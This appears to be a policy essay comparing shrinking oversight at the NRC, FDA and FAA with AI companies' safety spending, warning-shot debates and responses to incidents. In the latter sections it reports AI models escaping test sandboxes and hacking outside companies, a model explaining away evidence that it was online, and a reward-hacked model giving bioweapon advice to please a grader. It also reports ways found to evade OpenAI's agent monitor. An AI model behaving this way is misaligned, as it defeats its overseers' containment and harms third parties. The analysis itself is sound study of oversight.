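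Nuclear oversight is clearly shrinking relative to the industry's planned growth. The same thing happened in the late 1960s, when the AEC's workload grew much faster than its staff, but this time the number of staff has fallen. The number of operating reactors has barely changed, so for now the gap between workload and staff is mostly in licensing. The NRC also left some of its planned 2025 inspections unfinished, but it attributes this to the government shutdown that October.

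None of this measures a fall in safety. The MIT study estimates one core-damage accident in 10,000 reactor-years, or about one every 106 years for the country's roughly 94 reactors. Even if that rate doubled, there would be a 90 percent chance of no such accident in the next five years. Equipment failures and unplanned shutdowns would show a problem sooner.

### The FDA since 2025

In March 2025 the Department of Health and Human Services announced that the FDA would lose about 3,500 jobs, nearly a fifth of its staff. The department promised to spare the people who review drugs and inspect factories. But the April layoffs included staff who arranged inspectors' travel and negotiated user fees, and the agency later called some employees back. Many reviewers also left by choice.

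The FDA's output held up better than critics expected. Its drug center approved 46 new drugs in 2025, compared with 50 in 2024. Some decisions came late. In June 2025, KalVista, a small company awaiting a decision on a drug for a rare swelling disease, said the FDA had missed its deadline because of a heavy workload and limited resources. The FDA approved the drug a few weeks later. Oversight per drug has shrunk, because the agency is handling about as many new drugs with far fewer people.

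In February 2026 the FDA's leaders said that they would normally ask for one main trial of a new drug instead of two, along with supporting evidence. By the usual statistical standard, a useless drug has about a 1 in 40 chance of passing one trial by luck and about a 1 in 1,600 chance of passing two. The change is smaller than these odds suggest, because Congress had explicitly allowed approval based on a single trial since 1997, and the FDA had often accepted one, especially for cancer and rare diseases. A single large trial with a stricter statistical threshold can also be as convincing as two ordinary ones.

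Dropping a trial can also weaken the evidence on side effects. If that halves the number of patients, a side effect has to be about twice as common before a company can expect to detect it. Supporters of dropping a trial reply that companies will save time and money and that patients will get good drugs sooner. This argument is strong, because many people died waiting for heart drugs in the 1970s.

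The agency hasn't loosened every standard. In May 2025 it said it would want placebo-controlled trials before approving new Covid boosters for healthy people under 65, which made approval harder. It is too early to know whether the cuts or the one-trial policy have harmed anyone. Vioxx was on the market for five years before Merck withdrew it, so the dangers of a drug approved in 2026 might not become clear until the 2030s.

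### Aviation inspectors and controllers

Aviation has lost fewer people. The Congressional Research Service reported in July 2025 that the FAA expected about 1,200 employees, roughly 3 percent of its workforce, to take that year's incentives to leave, and that controllers and safety inspectors weren't eligible. About 8,000 people worked in the FAA office that regulates airlines and manufacturers.

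That office's budget has hardly changed. It received $1,832 million in fiscal 2025 and $1,800 million in 2026, and the FAA requested $1,836 million for 2027. Part of the dip may come from a reorganization, since a new office for managing safety received $49 million in 2026. Even allowing for that, funding is at best just keeping up with inflation, while Boeing's production limit has risen by more than 10 percent. Rocket launches are also adding to the agency's work. It expects launch and reentry permits to rise 74 percent above their 2024 level and has asked for 70 more inspectors.

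The number of air traffic controllers is recovering from a low level. GAO found that the FAA had about 6 percent fewer controllers in 2025 than in 2015, while the system handled about 10 percent more flights. The FAA hired 2,029 trainees in fiscal 2025 and plans to hire 2,200 in 2026 and 2,300 in 2027. A trainee can take several years to qualify, and many drop out, so the hiring figures overstate the increase in working controllers.

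Experts don't agree on how many air traffic controllers the United States needs. The FAA's traditional method gives a target of 12,242, while a method based on surveys of staff at each facility gives 14,633. The Congressional Research Service counted about 14,500 controllers, around 22 percent of whom were still training on the job. An outside review favored improving the traditional method and found that the shortage was partly due to how controllers were distributed, with too few at some facilities.

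Controller staffing is starting to grow again relative to traffic, while the inspection of manufacturers and airlines is growing more slowly than the work to be inspected, if at all. A shortage of controllers doesn't lead directly to crashes, because the FAA can space aircraft farther apart and delay flights, so much of the harm is late arrivals. A shortage of inspectors is less visible, because airlines keep flying when an inspector's visit is overdue.

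## How much is spent on AI safety, and whether it follows capability

The FAA, the NRC and the FDA publish their budgets every year, so anyone can check whether oversight is keeping up with the industry. AI companies publish almost nothing comparable. The few available figures show that these companies spend far more on safety than they did in 2023, but not whether safety has kept up with what the models can do, because almost every figure covers only one date.

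### What counts as AI safety work

AI safety work includes testing models for dangerous abilities, training them to refuse harmful requests, studying how they work internally, and monitoring their behavior after release. Much of this work also improves the product. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, for example, people compare a model's answers, and the model is trained to give more answers like the ones they prefer. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind developed the method in 2017, partly to get AI systems to do what people want. In 2022, OpenAI used it to help turn a text-prediction model into ChatGPT.

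Airlines have a similar problem classifying engine overhauls, but an overhaul doesn't make an aircraft more dangerous. AI safety research can make models more dangerous if it also makes them more capable.

Monitoring is also hard to classify. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, runs a system that checks the actions of its internal AI agents before they carry them out. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, Anthropic analyzed more than a billion agent decisions from August 2026 and found that the system had blocked about one in 47,000. A blocked action might have been an attempt to escape control or a clumsy command that would have deleted a colleague's files. A company would want to stop the second kind even if it didn't care about catastrophes.

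### Anthropic's estimate of 6 percent

The best company figure comes from Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026. Anthropic estimated that from July 13 to 20, about 6 percent of the computing power it used for AI research and development went to safety research. In the part of that research and development led by AI, the share was about 12 percent.

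Anthropic calls the estimate conservative because it excludes work that advances both safety and capability, as well as the compute used to run the company's safety classifiers (programs that screen for dangerous content). The company also warns that safety research often needs less compute than training a frontier model, so 6 percent of the compute could support much more than 6 percent of the researchers. But the estimate covers only one week, and a large training run that started or ended that week would have changed the share even if the amount of safety work stayed the same.

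Outsiders can't check the number yet. Anthropic would first have to publish its definitions and let someone rerun its classification on a random sample, according to a Korean summary of the method (Park, 2026, *Anthropic, 내부의 AI 개발 속도를 측정하는 3가지 지표 공개 공개*). Anthropic plans to give evaluators from several outside organizations access to its systems and data. Compute is a sensible thing for them to audit because the company considers it one of the most verifiable inputs to AI research (Wheatley, 2026, *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*).

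We can turn the percentage into a rough dollar amount. You, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, an analysis for the research group Epoch AI, puts the company's bill for compute and infrastructure at just under $10 billion for the third quarter of 2026. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, by the economist Li Gan, puts the share that served paying customers at no more than 27 to 38 percent. If all the rest went to research and development, safety research got about 4 percent of the total, or $400 million in the quarter. (Some of the rest probably served free users, which would make the figure lower.)

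Anthropic's revenue that quarter was $17 billion, according to *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). Safety spending, counting only research compute, was therefore about 2.4 percent of revenue. Including salaries would raise the percentage, but Anthropic hasn't said how much it pays its safety researchers. Epoch AI doesn't list safety separately either in its breakdowns of AI companies' spending. It divides the 2025 expenses of Anthropic and two Chinese companies, Minimax and Z.ai, into research compute, other compute, staff and everything else.

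### How fast safety compute could have grown

Anthropic spent $433 million on compute in 2023. By the rough estimate above, it now spends nearly that much every quarter on compute for safety research. Even if all of its 2023 compute had gone to safety, its annual spending on safety compute would have grown almost fourfold.

That is a large increase, but total compute spending grew about 90-fold over the same period. The elasticity depends on safety's share of compute spending in 2023, which Anthropic hasn't published. If the share was already 4 percent, the elasticity is 1. If it was 10 percent, the elasticity is about 0.8, and if it was 30 percent, about 0.55. A company's safety budget can therefore grow 36-fold while its share of compute spending falls by more than half, as in the 10 percent case, so critics and defenders can both cite accurate figures.

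Figures for two dates are available for a related elasticity, that of Anthropic's compute spending relative to its revenue. The company spent about $6.8 billion on compute in 2025, on revenue of $4.5 billion. In the third quarter of 2026 it was spending at a rate of almost $40 billion a year, on revenue of $68 billion a year. These figures give an elasticity of about 0.65, so safety's share of revenue would shrink if it got a constant share of compute. The estimate is approximate because the 2025 figures come from press reports of the company's projections.

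### What became of OpenAI's 20 percent

In July 2023 OpenAI promised that over the next four years it would devote 20 percent of the compute it had already secured to controlling AI systems much smarter than people. It set up a team for this work, led by its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and the researcher Jan Leike. Both left in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the team. Leike wrote that his team had sometimes struggled to get compute. Fortune reported that month, citing people familiar with the team, that it had never received anything close to 20 percent and that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down its requests.

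OpenAI still does safety research in other teams, and it hasn't published how much of the promised compute those teams used. But the promise would have lost most of its value even if OpenAI had kept it, because it covered a share of the compute that OpenAI had in 2023. That amount was fixed, so its elasticity was zero. According to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*, OpenAI's compute spending triples every year. At that rate, it would be 27 times as high after three years, and a fifth of the 2023 level would be about 0.7 percent of the new total.

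### Counting publications

Lacking data on spending, people have tried to judge the companies' priorities from what they publish. Finke (2026), in *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, collected 59 posts from OpenAI's blog, 86 posts from Anthropic's and 233 papers from Google DeepMind's index. He used a Google language model to estimate from the titles whether each one was about safety, capabilities or something else, then fitted a trend for each company through 2025. The share of safety work rose at OpenAI, rose slightly at DeepMind and fell at Anthropic, which has the strongest reputation for safety of the three.

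The fall at Anthropic may be an artifact. A commenter pointed out that Finke had missed a separate Anthropic website where its alignment researchers publish much of their work. Finke suggests that the people who build Anthropic's products may also have started to write more. The numbers are also small. OpenAI's 59 posts over ten years average about six a year, so one more safety post can shift a year's share by well over ten percentage points.

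Publication counts mostly measure what a company is willing to share, and this is the hardest problem to fix. Companies rarely publish the research that makes their best models more capable, because competitors would copy it, but they have much less reason to hide safety research. This makes safety's share of their research look larger. DeepMind also publishes a lot of science unrelated to chatbots, which makes its safety share look smaller.

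Another commenter objected to the whole exercise, arguing that none of these companies does any work that could prevent AI from killing everyone. He thought the world would be slightly safer without their safety teams, because it would be easier to persuade governments to shut the companies down. By that standard, the safety share is zero at every company. Few people who study AI safety go that far, but many would exclude some of the work that the companies count as safety.

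### Donors and governments

Outside funders pay for research that AI companies have little reason to fund, including investigations of the companies themselves. The largest donor is Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until late 2025. Third-party estimates put its AI safety grants at roughly $50 million in 2023. Open Philanthropy's *A Call for AI Safety Research*, from early 2025, invited proposals for technical research on AI systems that might pursue goals nobody gave them, and the foundation planned to spend about $40 million on this research.

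One of its grants, of $36 million, supports Redwood Research, a nonprofit that helped investigate an incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into another company. The grant is large for a small research group, but Anthropic, at its third-quarter rate, spends that much on compute in about eight hours.

More money might not have helped much in the short run. Peter Favaloro, who works on these grants, wrote that the foundation had made too few of them, partly because it struggled to hire people with the technical knowledge to judge applications. But when the foundation looked for opportunities it had missed, he says, it found surprisingly few excellent projects ready to start. Safety work requires trained people as well as money, and the number of trained people can't triple every year as a chip budget can.

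Some outside groups also depend on AI companies for things that are hard to buy. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, is funded by donations and doesn't accept payment for its evaluations, according to *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026). But AI companies give it access to their models and let it use them for free, and it could do much less without this help.

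Government budgets are small by comparison. In 2023 Britain announced £100 million for the taskforce that became its AI Security Institute, a little more than Anthropic now spends on compute in a day. The £100 million was initial funding, not an annual budget, so it can't be used as a baseline for measuring growth in spending. Congress set aside up to $10 million for the American institute in fiscal 2024.

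The table compares these figures with the industry's growth. The revenue figures, from *An update on AI’s most important number* (You and Bye, 2026), are recent revenue extrapolated to a full year.

| Measure | Earlier figure | Later figure | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's compute spending | $433 million (2023) | almost $40 billion a year (third quarter of 2026) | about 90-fold |
| Combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $30 billion a year (start of 2026) | $105 billion a year (August 2026) | 3.5-fold |
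| Safety share of Anthropic's research compute | not published | 6% (July 2026) | unknown |
| OpenAI's compute for safety | 20% of its 2023 compute (promised) | not published | unknown |
| Open Philanthropy's AI safety grants | roughly $50 million (2023) | no comparable total | unknown |
| British institute | £100 million (2023, start-up money) | no comparable total | unknown |

We have comparable figures from two dates only for the industry's size, so we can't calculate an elasticity for any measure of safety work. Open Philanthropy's grants would have had to reach about $4.5 billion a year to keep pace with Anthropic's compute, and they clearly haven't. But a foundation isn't responsible for matching one company's growth, and a researcher who studies how to test models doesn't need 90 times the budget just because the models are larger.

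### Donations tied to share prices

Philanthropy could soon grow much faster, because many AI safety donors own shares in AI companies. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who has long funded safety research, led Anthropic's first large investment round in 2021. Dustin Moskovitz, Coefficient Giving's main funder, also invested. Anthropic's co-founders have promised to give away 80 percent of their wealth.

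The value of their shares has risen quickly. Anthropic announced a valuation of $380 billion in February 2026 and $965 billion in May, according to titles listed by Plushcap, a site that indexes companies' blog posts. Excluding the $65 billion of new investment in the later figure, an existing share became about 2.4 times as valuable in three and a half months. A donor who gives away a fixed percentage of such shares every year would have given about 2.4 times as much without making any new decision about safety.

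AI's growth could fund safety through philanthropy on a scale that aviation, nuclear power and drugs never had. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reports that Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient Giving, expects AI wealth to add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy. The projection covers all causes and depends on Anthropic and OpenAI going public. If 5 percent of the money went to AI safety, that would be $2 billion a year, slightly more than the rough estimate of what Anthropic spends on safety compute.

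This channel is unreliable because donations fall when share prices do. Airline ticket taxes also fall when traffic does, but fewer flights mean fewer chances to crash. A fall in AI share prices wouldn't remove the models that people are already using. And if a serious AI accident caused the fall, donors would have less to give just when more people wanted to spend on safety. After Three Mile Island, by contrast, the NRC could make utilities pay for safety regardless of their share prices.

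Donors can avoid most of this by selling their shares and holding other assets, which a stock market listing makes much easier. Selling would also reduce a conflict of interest. Stan argues that independent scrutiny of AI increasingly depends on the valuations of the companies being scrutinized. A donor with most of his wealth in one company loses money if a nonprofit he funds persuades the government to slow that company down. Some donors clearly fund such nonprofits anyway, but the staff will know where the money comes from.

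### How much spending would be justified

These figures don't show how much should be spent. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?*, addresses this using the value of a statistical life, which he puts at about $10 million. At that value, avoiding a 1 percent chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than a year's GDP per person in the United States. Spread over two decades, this is about 5 percent of GDP a year.

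Jones compares this with the pandemic, when the United States gave up about 4 percent of GDP, mostly through reduced economic activity, to deal with a mortality risk of around 0.3 percent. Many experts think the risk from advanced AI over the next decade or two is at least that large. In Jones's full model, spending at least 1 percent of GDP a year to reduce that risk is justified in most of the scenarios he considers, even if future generations are given no weight.

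One percent of American GDP is over $300 billion a year. If ten companies each spent as much on safety compute as Anthropic is roughly estimated to spend, together they would spend about a twentieth of that.

The 5 percent figure assumes that the money would eliminate the risk, which no one can promise. Spending 1 percent of GDP for 20 years costs each American roughly $18,000. At $10 million per life, that is worth paying if it lowers everyone's chance of dying in an AI catastrophe by about 0.2 percentage points. Someone who puts the whole risk below 0.2 percent should therefore reject the proposal, and so should someone who puts it at 20 percent but thinks money can't reduce it. I find the second objection more serious because of the shortage of good projects that Favaloro described, but it applies more to a sudden jump in spending than to a gradual increase.

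Jones's argument is about how much a country should spend. A company that bears only a small part of the harm from a catastrophe will spend much less, for the same reason as an airline does when it bears only part of the cost of a crash.

### Whether customers or capability research should pay

A lab has a limited amount of compute at any moment, so any increase for safety research has to come from another use. Gan asks whether to take it from serving customers or from capability research, which aims to make models more powerful. In his model, a lab starts with 50 percent of its compute in capability research, 5 percent in safety research and 45 percent in serving customers. At full speed, the lab takes 18 months to get from an AI that can automate coding to one that outperforms the top human experts, with a 75 percent chance of losing control of AI along the way. Gan took the 18 months and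 the 75 percent from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and he also reports results for a 25 percent risk.

Compute for safety work can come from serving customers or from capability research. Taking it from customers keeps every new capability on schedule but gives them less service in the meantime. Taking it from research slows progress, which gives safety researchers more time to learn before each new level of capability but also exposes people to the danger at each level for longer. On balance, a unit of safety compute taken from research removes 25 percent more risk than one taken from customers, but it also delays the finished technology.

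How much service customers lose because of the delay depends on how much of the research compute they could use afterward. If they could use all of it as soon as the research is finished, they lose a lot, and taking compute from customers removes more risk for each unit of service lost. If they could use none of it, taking compute from research is better. The two sources are equally good when customers would end up with 63.5 percent of all compute.

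The answer also changes if a lab already puts more than about 64 percent of its compute into capability research, because a cut then delays it less. Gan says that, according to Anthropic's accounts, at least 73 percent of its compute goes to uses other than serving paying customers, so the cut should come from capability research. But his own range allows paying customers up to 38 percent. That would leave 62 percent, only part of it for capability research, so Anthropic could be below the threshold.

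In this model, moving compute from customers to safety lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 51 percent, or from 25 to 14 percent in the milder case. These figures assume that customers lose at most about two months' worth of service and that more of the safety compute is used early. Early work helps more because it protects against everything that comes later.

These results assume that there is only one lab, that a regulator can see and enforce how it uses its compute, and that the danger ends once the AI outperforms the top experts. In practice, a lab under such a rule could relabel capability research as safety research, and an inspector would struggle to prove it. Others have proposed larger shares without this kind of model. In 2024, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and his co-authors called for at least a third of AI research budgets to go to safety and ethical use, more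 than five times the share of research compute that Anthropic devotes to safety.

Gan's formula for learning also shows what faster progress does to a fixed share. He assumes that half of what a lab learns about safety each month needs no dedicated compute, and that the other half grows with the square root of the safety share *s*:

monthly learning = 1/2 + 1/2 × √(s / 5%)

Doubling the safety share from 5 to 10 percent therefore raises learning by only about a fifth. Chan and Huamani report METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast in the fall of 2026 as a year earlier. If each new level of capability arrives in half the time, a lab has to learn twice as fast to know as much by the time it reaches that level. Its safety share would have to rise from 5 to 45 percent under the formula.

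AI might supply part of that increase. METR's researchers think much of the faster development is due to help from AI, and the same models can work on safety. They will probably help less with safety if they are best at tasks with a clear measure of success, because it is often hard to tell whether a safety method has worked.

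## Whether the AI incidents of 2026 acted as a warning shot

In the older industries, several of the largest jumps in safety spending followed an accident. The first chance to see whether AI follows this pattern may have come in the summer of 2026, when models from four companies broke into real computer systems during tests. The break-ins caused no known injuries. People who work on AI safety call such an event a warning shot, because it is serious enough to show a danger but small enough to leave time to respond.

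### Break-ins during tests

On July 16, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, announced that an unusually automated attacker had broken into its systems. The company had reported the attack to the police before it knew who was responsible. Five days later, OpenAI revealed that its own models had carried out the attack. Booth (2026) reports in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* that OpenAI was testing how well the models could exploit vulnerable software. The models hacked the systems that ran the test, escaped and attacked Hugging Face.

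OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to investigate its own tests. On July 30 it reported three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorized access to real systems (*Improving our alignment and security efforts*, 2026). A mistake in an outside tester's setup had left the models connected to the internet, although they had been told they had no access. On August 4, Britain's AI Security Institute reported another case, from a test in which a Claude model had deliberately been given internet access. CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026) and The Indian Express's *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (2026) describe similar events at Meta and Google.

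Booth writes that the Hugging Face attack had limited immediate consequences, but that similar behavior in a hospital or a power grid could have been much worse. Many people called the attack a warning shot. Muncaster (2026) reports in *OpenAI* that OpenAI was using the phrase too by late August.

### Whether people respond to warning shots

The hopeful view depends on four claims: AI will fail visibly before it fails catastrophically, people will recognize the failure as a warning, their alarm will lead them to act, and they will act soon enough.

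The first claim used to be in serious doubt. *Preparing for a warning shot*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, recalls that early arguments about AI safety often assumed everything would seem fine until it was too late. The essay suggests this is less likely now, partly because models are very good at some things and poor at others. The incidents of summer 2026 support that view, since the models misbehaved publicly without causing a catastrophe.

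For the third claim, *Warning shots risk in the age of epistemological collapse* gives the example of Sputnik, the satellite the Soviet Union launched in October 1957. Americans already knew that Soviet science was advancing, but Sputnik made them take it seriously. By 1959 the National Science Foundation's annual budget had tripled. Sputnik killed nobody, so in that respect it resembles the 2026 incidents more than a plane crash does. But Americans spent that money catching up with a rival. If an AI incident mainly persuades governments that AI is powerful, they may spend more on building it.

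The best-known case against relying on warning shots comes from Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants to halt the development of more powerful AI. In *Warning shots probably wouldn't change the picture much*, Soares (2022) says that in early 2021 he advised people worried about AI to practice on pandemics by trying to get governments to ban gain-of-function research, which includes experiments that make viruses more dangerous. COVID had just killed millions of people. Governments often fund this research themselves, and few people have a financial interest in it, while enormous economic forces favor rushing ahead with AI. He argued that if campaigners couldn't win the easier fight right after a pandemic, they shouldn't expect to win the harder one after an AI incident. By 2022 he thought they had achieved almost nothing.

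One commenter replied with cases where governments did act: the September 11 attacks, the Y2K computer bug, the American program to secure Soviet nuclear weapons, and the tracking of asteroids. Officials dealt with Y2K and asteroids before any disaster. The commenter also listed factors that seem to matter, including sudden harm, a good story, influential advisers and options that already exist. These are close to the conditions that determined the response to the earlier accidents. A defender of Soares answered that his argument requires only that controlling advanced AI is harder than anything governments have managed so far, not that they fail at everything.

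Another commenter pointed out that President Biden's Build Back Better plan originally included $30 billion for pandemic preparedness, but the money was cut during negotiations in Congress. Its advocates were well enough connected to get it into the plan but not powerful enough to keep it there. Someone else noted that smaller sums were still under discussion.

COVID is a weaker test than Soares suggests, because scientists still disagree about where the virus came from. Nobody could show that a ban on gain-of-function research would have prevented the pandemic, whereas everyone knew that a collision had killed the passengers over the Grand Canyon. His standard, international control of AI, is also higher than the one that matters for safety spending, since an incident could fail to produce such control and still lead a company to double its safety budget. One of the replies makes a similar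 point, that a warning shot might change what the leading labs do even if no government acts.

The second claim, that people will recognize the failure, faces a different objection. A comment on *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry* quotes the writer Gwern, who responded to the erratic behavior of Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023 by calling a warning shot "a conclusion, not a fact or observation." Because nothing terrible has happened yet, anyone can dismiss the event as a small bug that engineers will soon fix. The essay's author was alarmed by ChatGPT, but only after years of working out what such a machine would imply. Most of the work came before the event, as it did with the radar plan of 1956.

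*Warning shots for AI existential risk* (2026) turns these doubts into a list of conditions. Some, such as a clear cause and a ready response, match those from the older industries. Among the new ones, the event must surprise people and make them hostile to further AI development rather than enthusiastic about it. The essay compares two cyberattacks from before capable AI agents existed. In 2015 hackers cut off power to about 230,000 Ukrainians for a few hours, but the attack made little lasting impression outside the security field. In 2021 a ransom attack on the billing systems of Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel company, damaged no equipment, but it led to gas lines and panic buying that millions of drivers noticed, and the White House got involved.

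The essay also warns that people may get used to attacks that worsen gradually, and that companies may respond to AI hacking by buying more AI for defense. It concludes that there may never be a warning shot that leads to an adequate response. An adequate response here means halting the development of superintelligence, which is also a much higher standard than a rise in safety spending.

### What companies and governments did

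The table lists the main responses to the incidents, plus one earlier change that some coverage treats as a response.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Kind | Published amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | Anthropic moves product engineers to security, reliability and privacy | staff | about 150 people, before the incidents |
| August 31 | Anthropic announces new monitoring, stronger isolation and rules for outside testers | changed practice | none |
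| September | Anthropic's chief executive calls on the industry to slow down | appeal | none |
| September | The United States announces an AI dialogue and an incident channel with China | diplomacy | none |
| September 28 | OpenAI delays a new model | changed practice | none |
| October | The US Super Intelligence Force holds its first meeting | committee | none |
| October | OpenAI describes wider monitoring of its own models | changed practice | none |
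| By mid-October | AI safety groups and donors spend money on elections | money | $48 million over the whole election cycle |

The only staff figure is for the 150 engineers who were moved, and the incidents didn't cause that move. Anthropic dates it to a security effort that it began in early April because its exposure was growing faster than its defenses. ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* reports the move as part of the August changes. Histories of the 1956 collision make the same mistake when they credit the crash for money that Congress had already voted. The increase was also temporary, because teams could return to their earlier work once they met strict criteria. Most did so by early summer, so many of the engineers had probably gone back before the July disclosures.

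Anthropic also froze changes to its training environments for about a month in April. These are the simulated tasks a model practices on during reinforcement learning, which rewards it for success. The company had been producing new ones faster than its staff and software could check them, much as reactor applications outpaced the Atomic Energy Commission's staff in the 1960s. During the freeze it flagged more than 10 percent of the environments it was using, for problems such as tasks a model could pass by cheating. All of this was growth-led safety effort, but in April the company largely overlooked tests by outside partners, where the incidents took place.

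After the July disclosures, Anthropic paused outside hacking tests of unreleased models and, for several weeks, its riskier training environments. It built a program that detects when a model tries to escape a test, blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. It also asked every outside group that tests unreleased models with weakened safeguards to run tests without internet access by default and to confirm before each evaluation that the environment is sealed. These changes must have taken staff time and computing power, but Anthropic hasn't published how much.

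OpenAI's change is easier to specify. Researchers from METR and Redwood Research spent three weeks testing the system that monitors OpenAI's internal agents. METR's *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (2026) reports that there were several ways to avoid the system and that nobody was monitoring reinforcement learning runs when the tests began. According to OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026), the company now monitors every such run and every evaluation of models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra. Monitoring costs more as a company trains and tests more, so if OpenAI keeps this rule, its spending on monitoring should grow with the industry.

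The remaining responses are mostly words so far. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the September appeal by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who argued that AI was increasingly building its own successors. Anthropic had already said that the world would benefit from a verifiable way for the whole industry to slow down together. Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reports the incident channel. According to *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026), the Super Intelligence Force commissioned a report on AI risks and assigned an official to set up incident reporting.

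The political money is the best-documented sum, but it isn't clearly a response to the incidents. *AI safety money floods into political races* (Curi, 2026) reports $48 million of spending over the election cycle, some of it before July. One donor, the investor Jacob Eliosoff, said he got involved because of early fundraising by Leading the Future, a political committee that opposes much AI regulation. Campaign spending also prevents harm only if the candidates win and then pass useful laws, so it barely fits the definition of safety spending.

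The incidents probably did more to weaken the other side. The political committee Leading the Future started with more than $100 million but reported no new donations in the third quarter of 2026. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, canceled a planned $25 million gift after his staff protested. Hashim and Irwin attribute the committee's troubles partly to the public reaction to the incidents and partly to mistakes, such as courting donors from both parties and then alienating them.

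No published figure shows a rise in safety staff or computing power after July, but one could appear soon. Anthropic estimated that 6 percent of its research compute went to safety from July 13 to 20. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack on July 21, so the estimate is a useful baseline. If Anthropic repeats it over several weeks with the same definitions, the result would show whether the share rose.

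### How the incidents score on the earlier conditions

Hindsight is less of a problem here than with the earlier accidents, because most of the outcome is still unknown.

The 2026 incidents have few visible victims, and a hacked technology company gets less sympathy than the family of a passenger killed in a plane crash. The victims are easier to picture in the lawsuit that eight state attorneys general filed against OpenAI in October over claims that ChatGPT harms minors. That lawsuit may lead OpenAI to spend more on protecting children, but this would do little to keep its agents inside test environments.

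The cause of the incidents is only partly clear. *A timeline of developments in AI safety* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that critics blame many of them on lax security at the companies. Anthropic agrees that security failed but also blames the models. Its preliminary finding is that the models explained away evidence that they were on the real internet, and that they were willing to do harm to finish a narrow task. The remedies differ greatly in cost, since closing an open connection is cheap but changing how companies train their models could be expensive.

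Anthropic tested the second explanation by training a model on 80 environments in which it could earn rewards by cheating. In simulations, that model broke out of its test and attacked other companies' systems. To satisfy a grader, it also gave advice on building bioweapons. Anthropic's ordinary models didn't go nearly as far in the same hacking simulations. This is good evidence that cheating during training can produce such behavior, but it doesn't show that cheating caused the July incidents. Anthropic doesn't claim that it was the only cause.

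Remedies were ready for the security failures but not for the training problem. There are many advocates, including employees of the companies. The condition least well met is a capable agency, because the federal government has no AI equivalent of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The Commission's power to order retrofits made up for the lack of visible victims at Three Mile Island.

If the earlier pattern holds, companies will probably adopt cheap ways of containing their models quickly, and Congress will probably be slow to require anything expensive until somebody gets hurt. Nine accidents are a weak basis for this forecast, but anyone can check it in a few years.

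More incidents could change the forecast in either direction. Balleisen says repeated crises help bring about reform, while *Warning shots for AI existential risk* predicts that repetition will make people less alarmed. The disclosures that followed were mostly smaller. In October Anthropic revealed that one of its models had sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. The website marked it as spam, and the police never saw it.

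### How far AI could grow before a law arrives

The Federal Aviation Act became law nearly 26 months after the Grand Canyon collision. American airlines flew only 14 percent more passenger-miles in 1958 than in 1956, so the industry was still much the same when the law passed.

Epoch AI found that Anthropic's spending on compute grows about fourfold a year. If a company's compute grows at that rate, then over 26 months it grows by a factor of:

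4^(26/12) ≈ 20

Counting from OpenAI's disclosure in July 2026, 26 months ends in September 2028. The same calculation for other delays gives:

| Accident and response | Delay | Growth in compute over that time |
|---|---|---|
| Grand Canyon collision to extra radar money | 1 month | 1.1 times |
| Sulfanilamide poisonings to the 1938 drug law | about 8 months | 2.5 times |
| Cerritos collision to the law requiring collision avoidance | 16 months | 6.3 times |
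| Grand Canyon collision to the Federal Aviation Act | 26 months | 20 times |
| Browns Ferry fire to the fire protection rule | 68 months | about 2,600 times |

The last figure is not a forecast, because shortages of money, chips or electricity would slow the growth long before then. But growth hasn't slowed yet. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an eightfold annual rate in 2026. Even at the 2025 rate, revenue would grow about 29-fold in 26 months.

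If Anthropic kept giving 6 percent of its research compute to safety, and research compute grew as fast as the total, safety compute would also grow twentyfold in the meantime, even without a law requiring it, but the supply of trained people and tested rules would grow more slowly.

Compute is also a poor measure of danger, so it helps to look at what the models can do. If Anthropic is improving its models twice as fast as it did before October 2025, in line with the estimate in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), 26 months would bring as much progress as 52 months did then. A government that wanted to act within the amount of progress that 26 months used to bring would have only 13 months.

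The estimate is uncertain. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives METR's range as roughly 1.3 to 3 times the earlier pace, so 26 months would equal 34 to 78 months of progress at the earlier pace. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the figure falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. METR tentatively attributes about 80 percent of the current speed-up to help from AI. It also found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from speeding up further over the next year, so 13 months may be too long.

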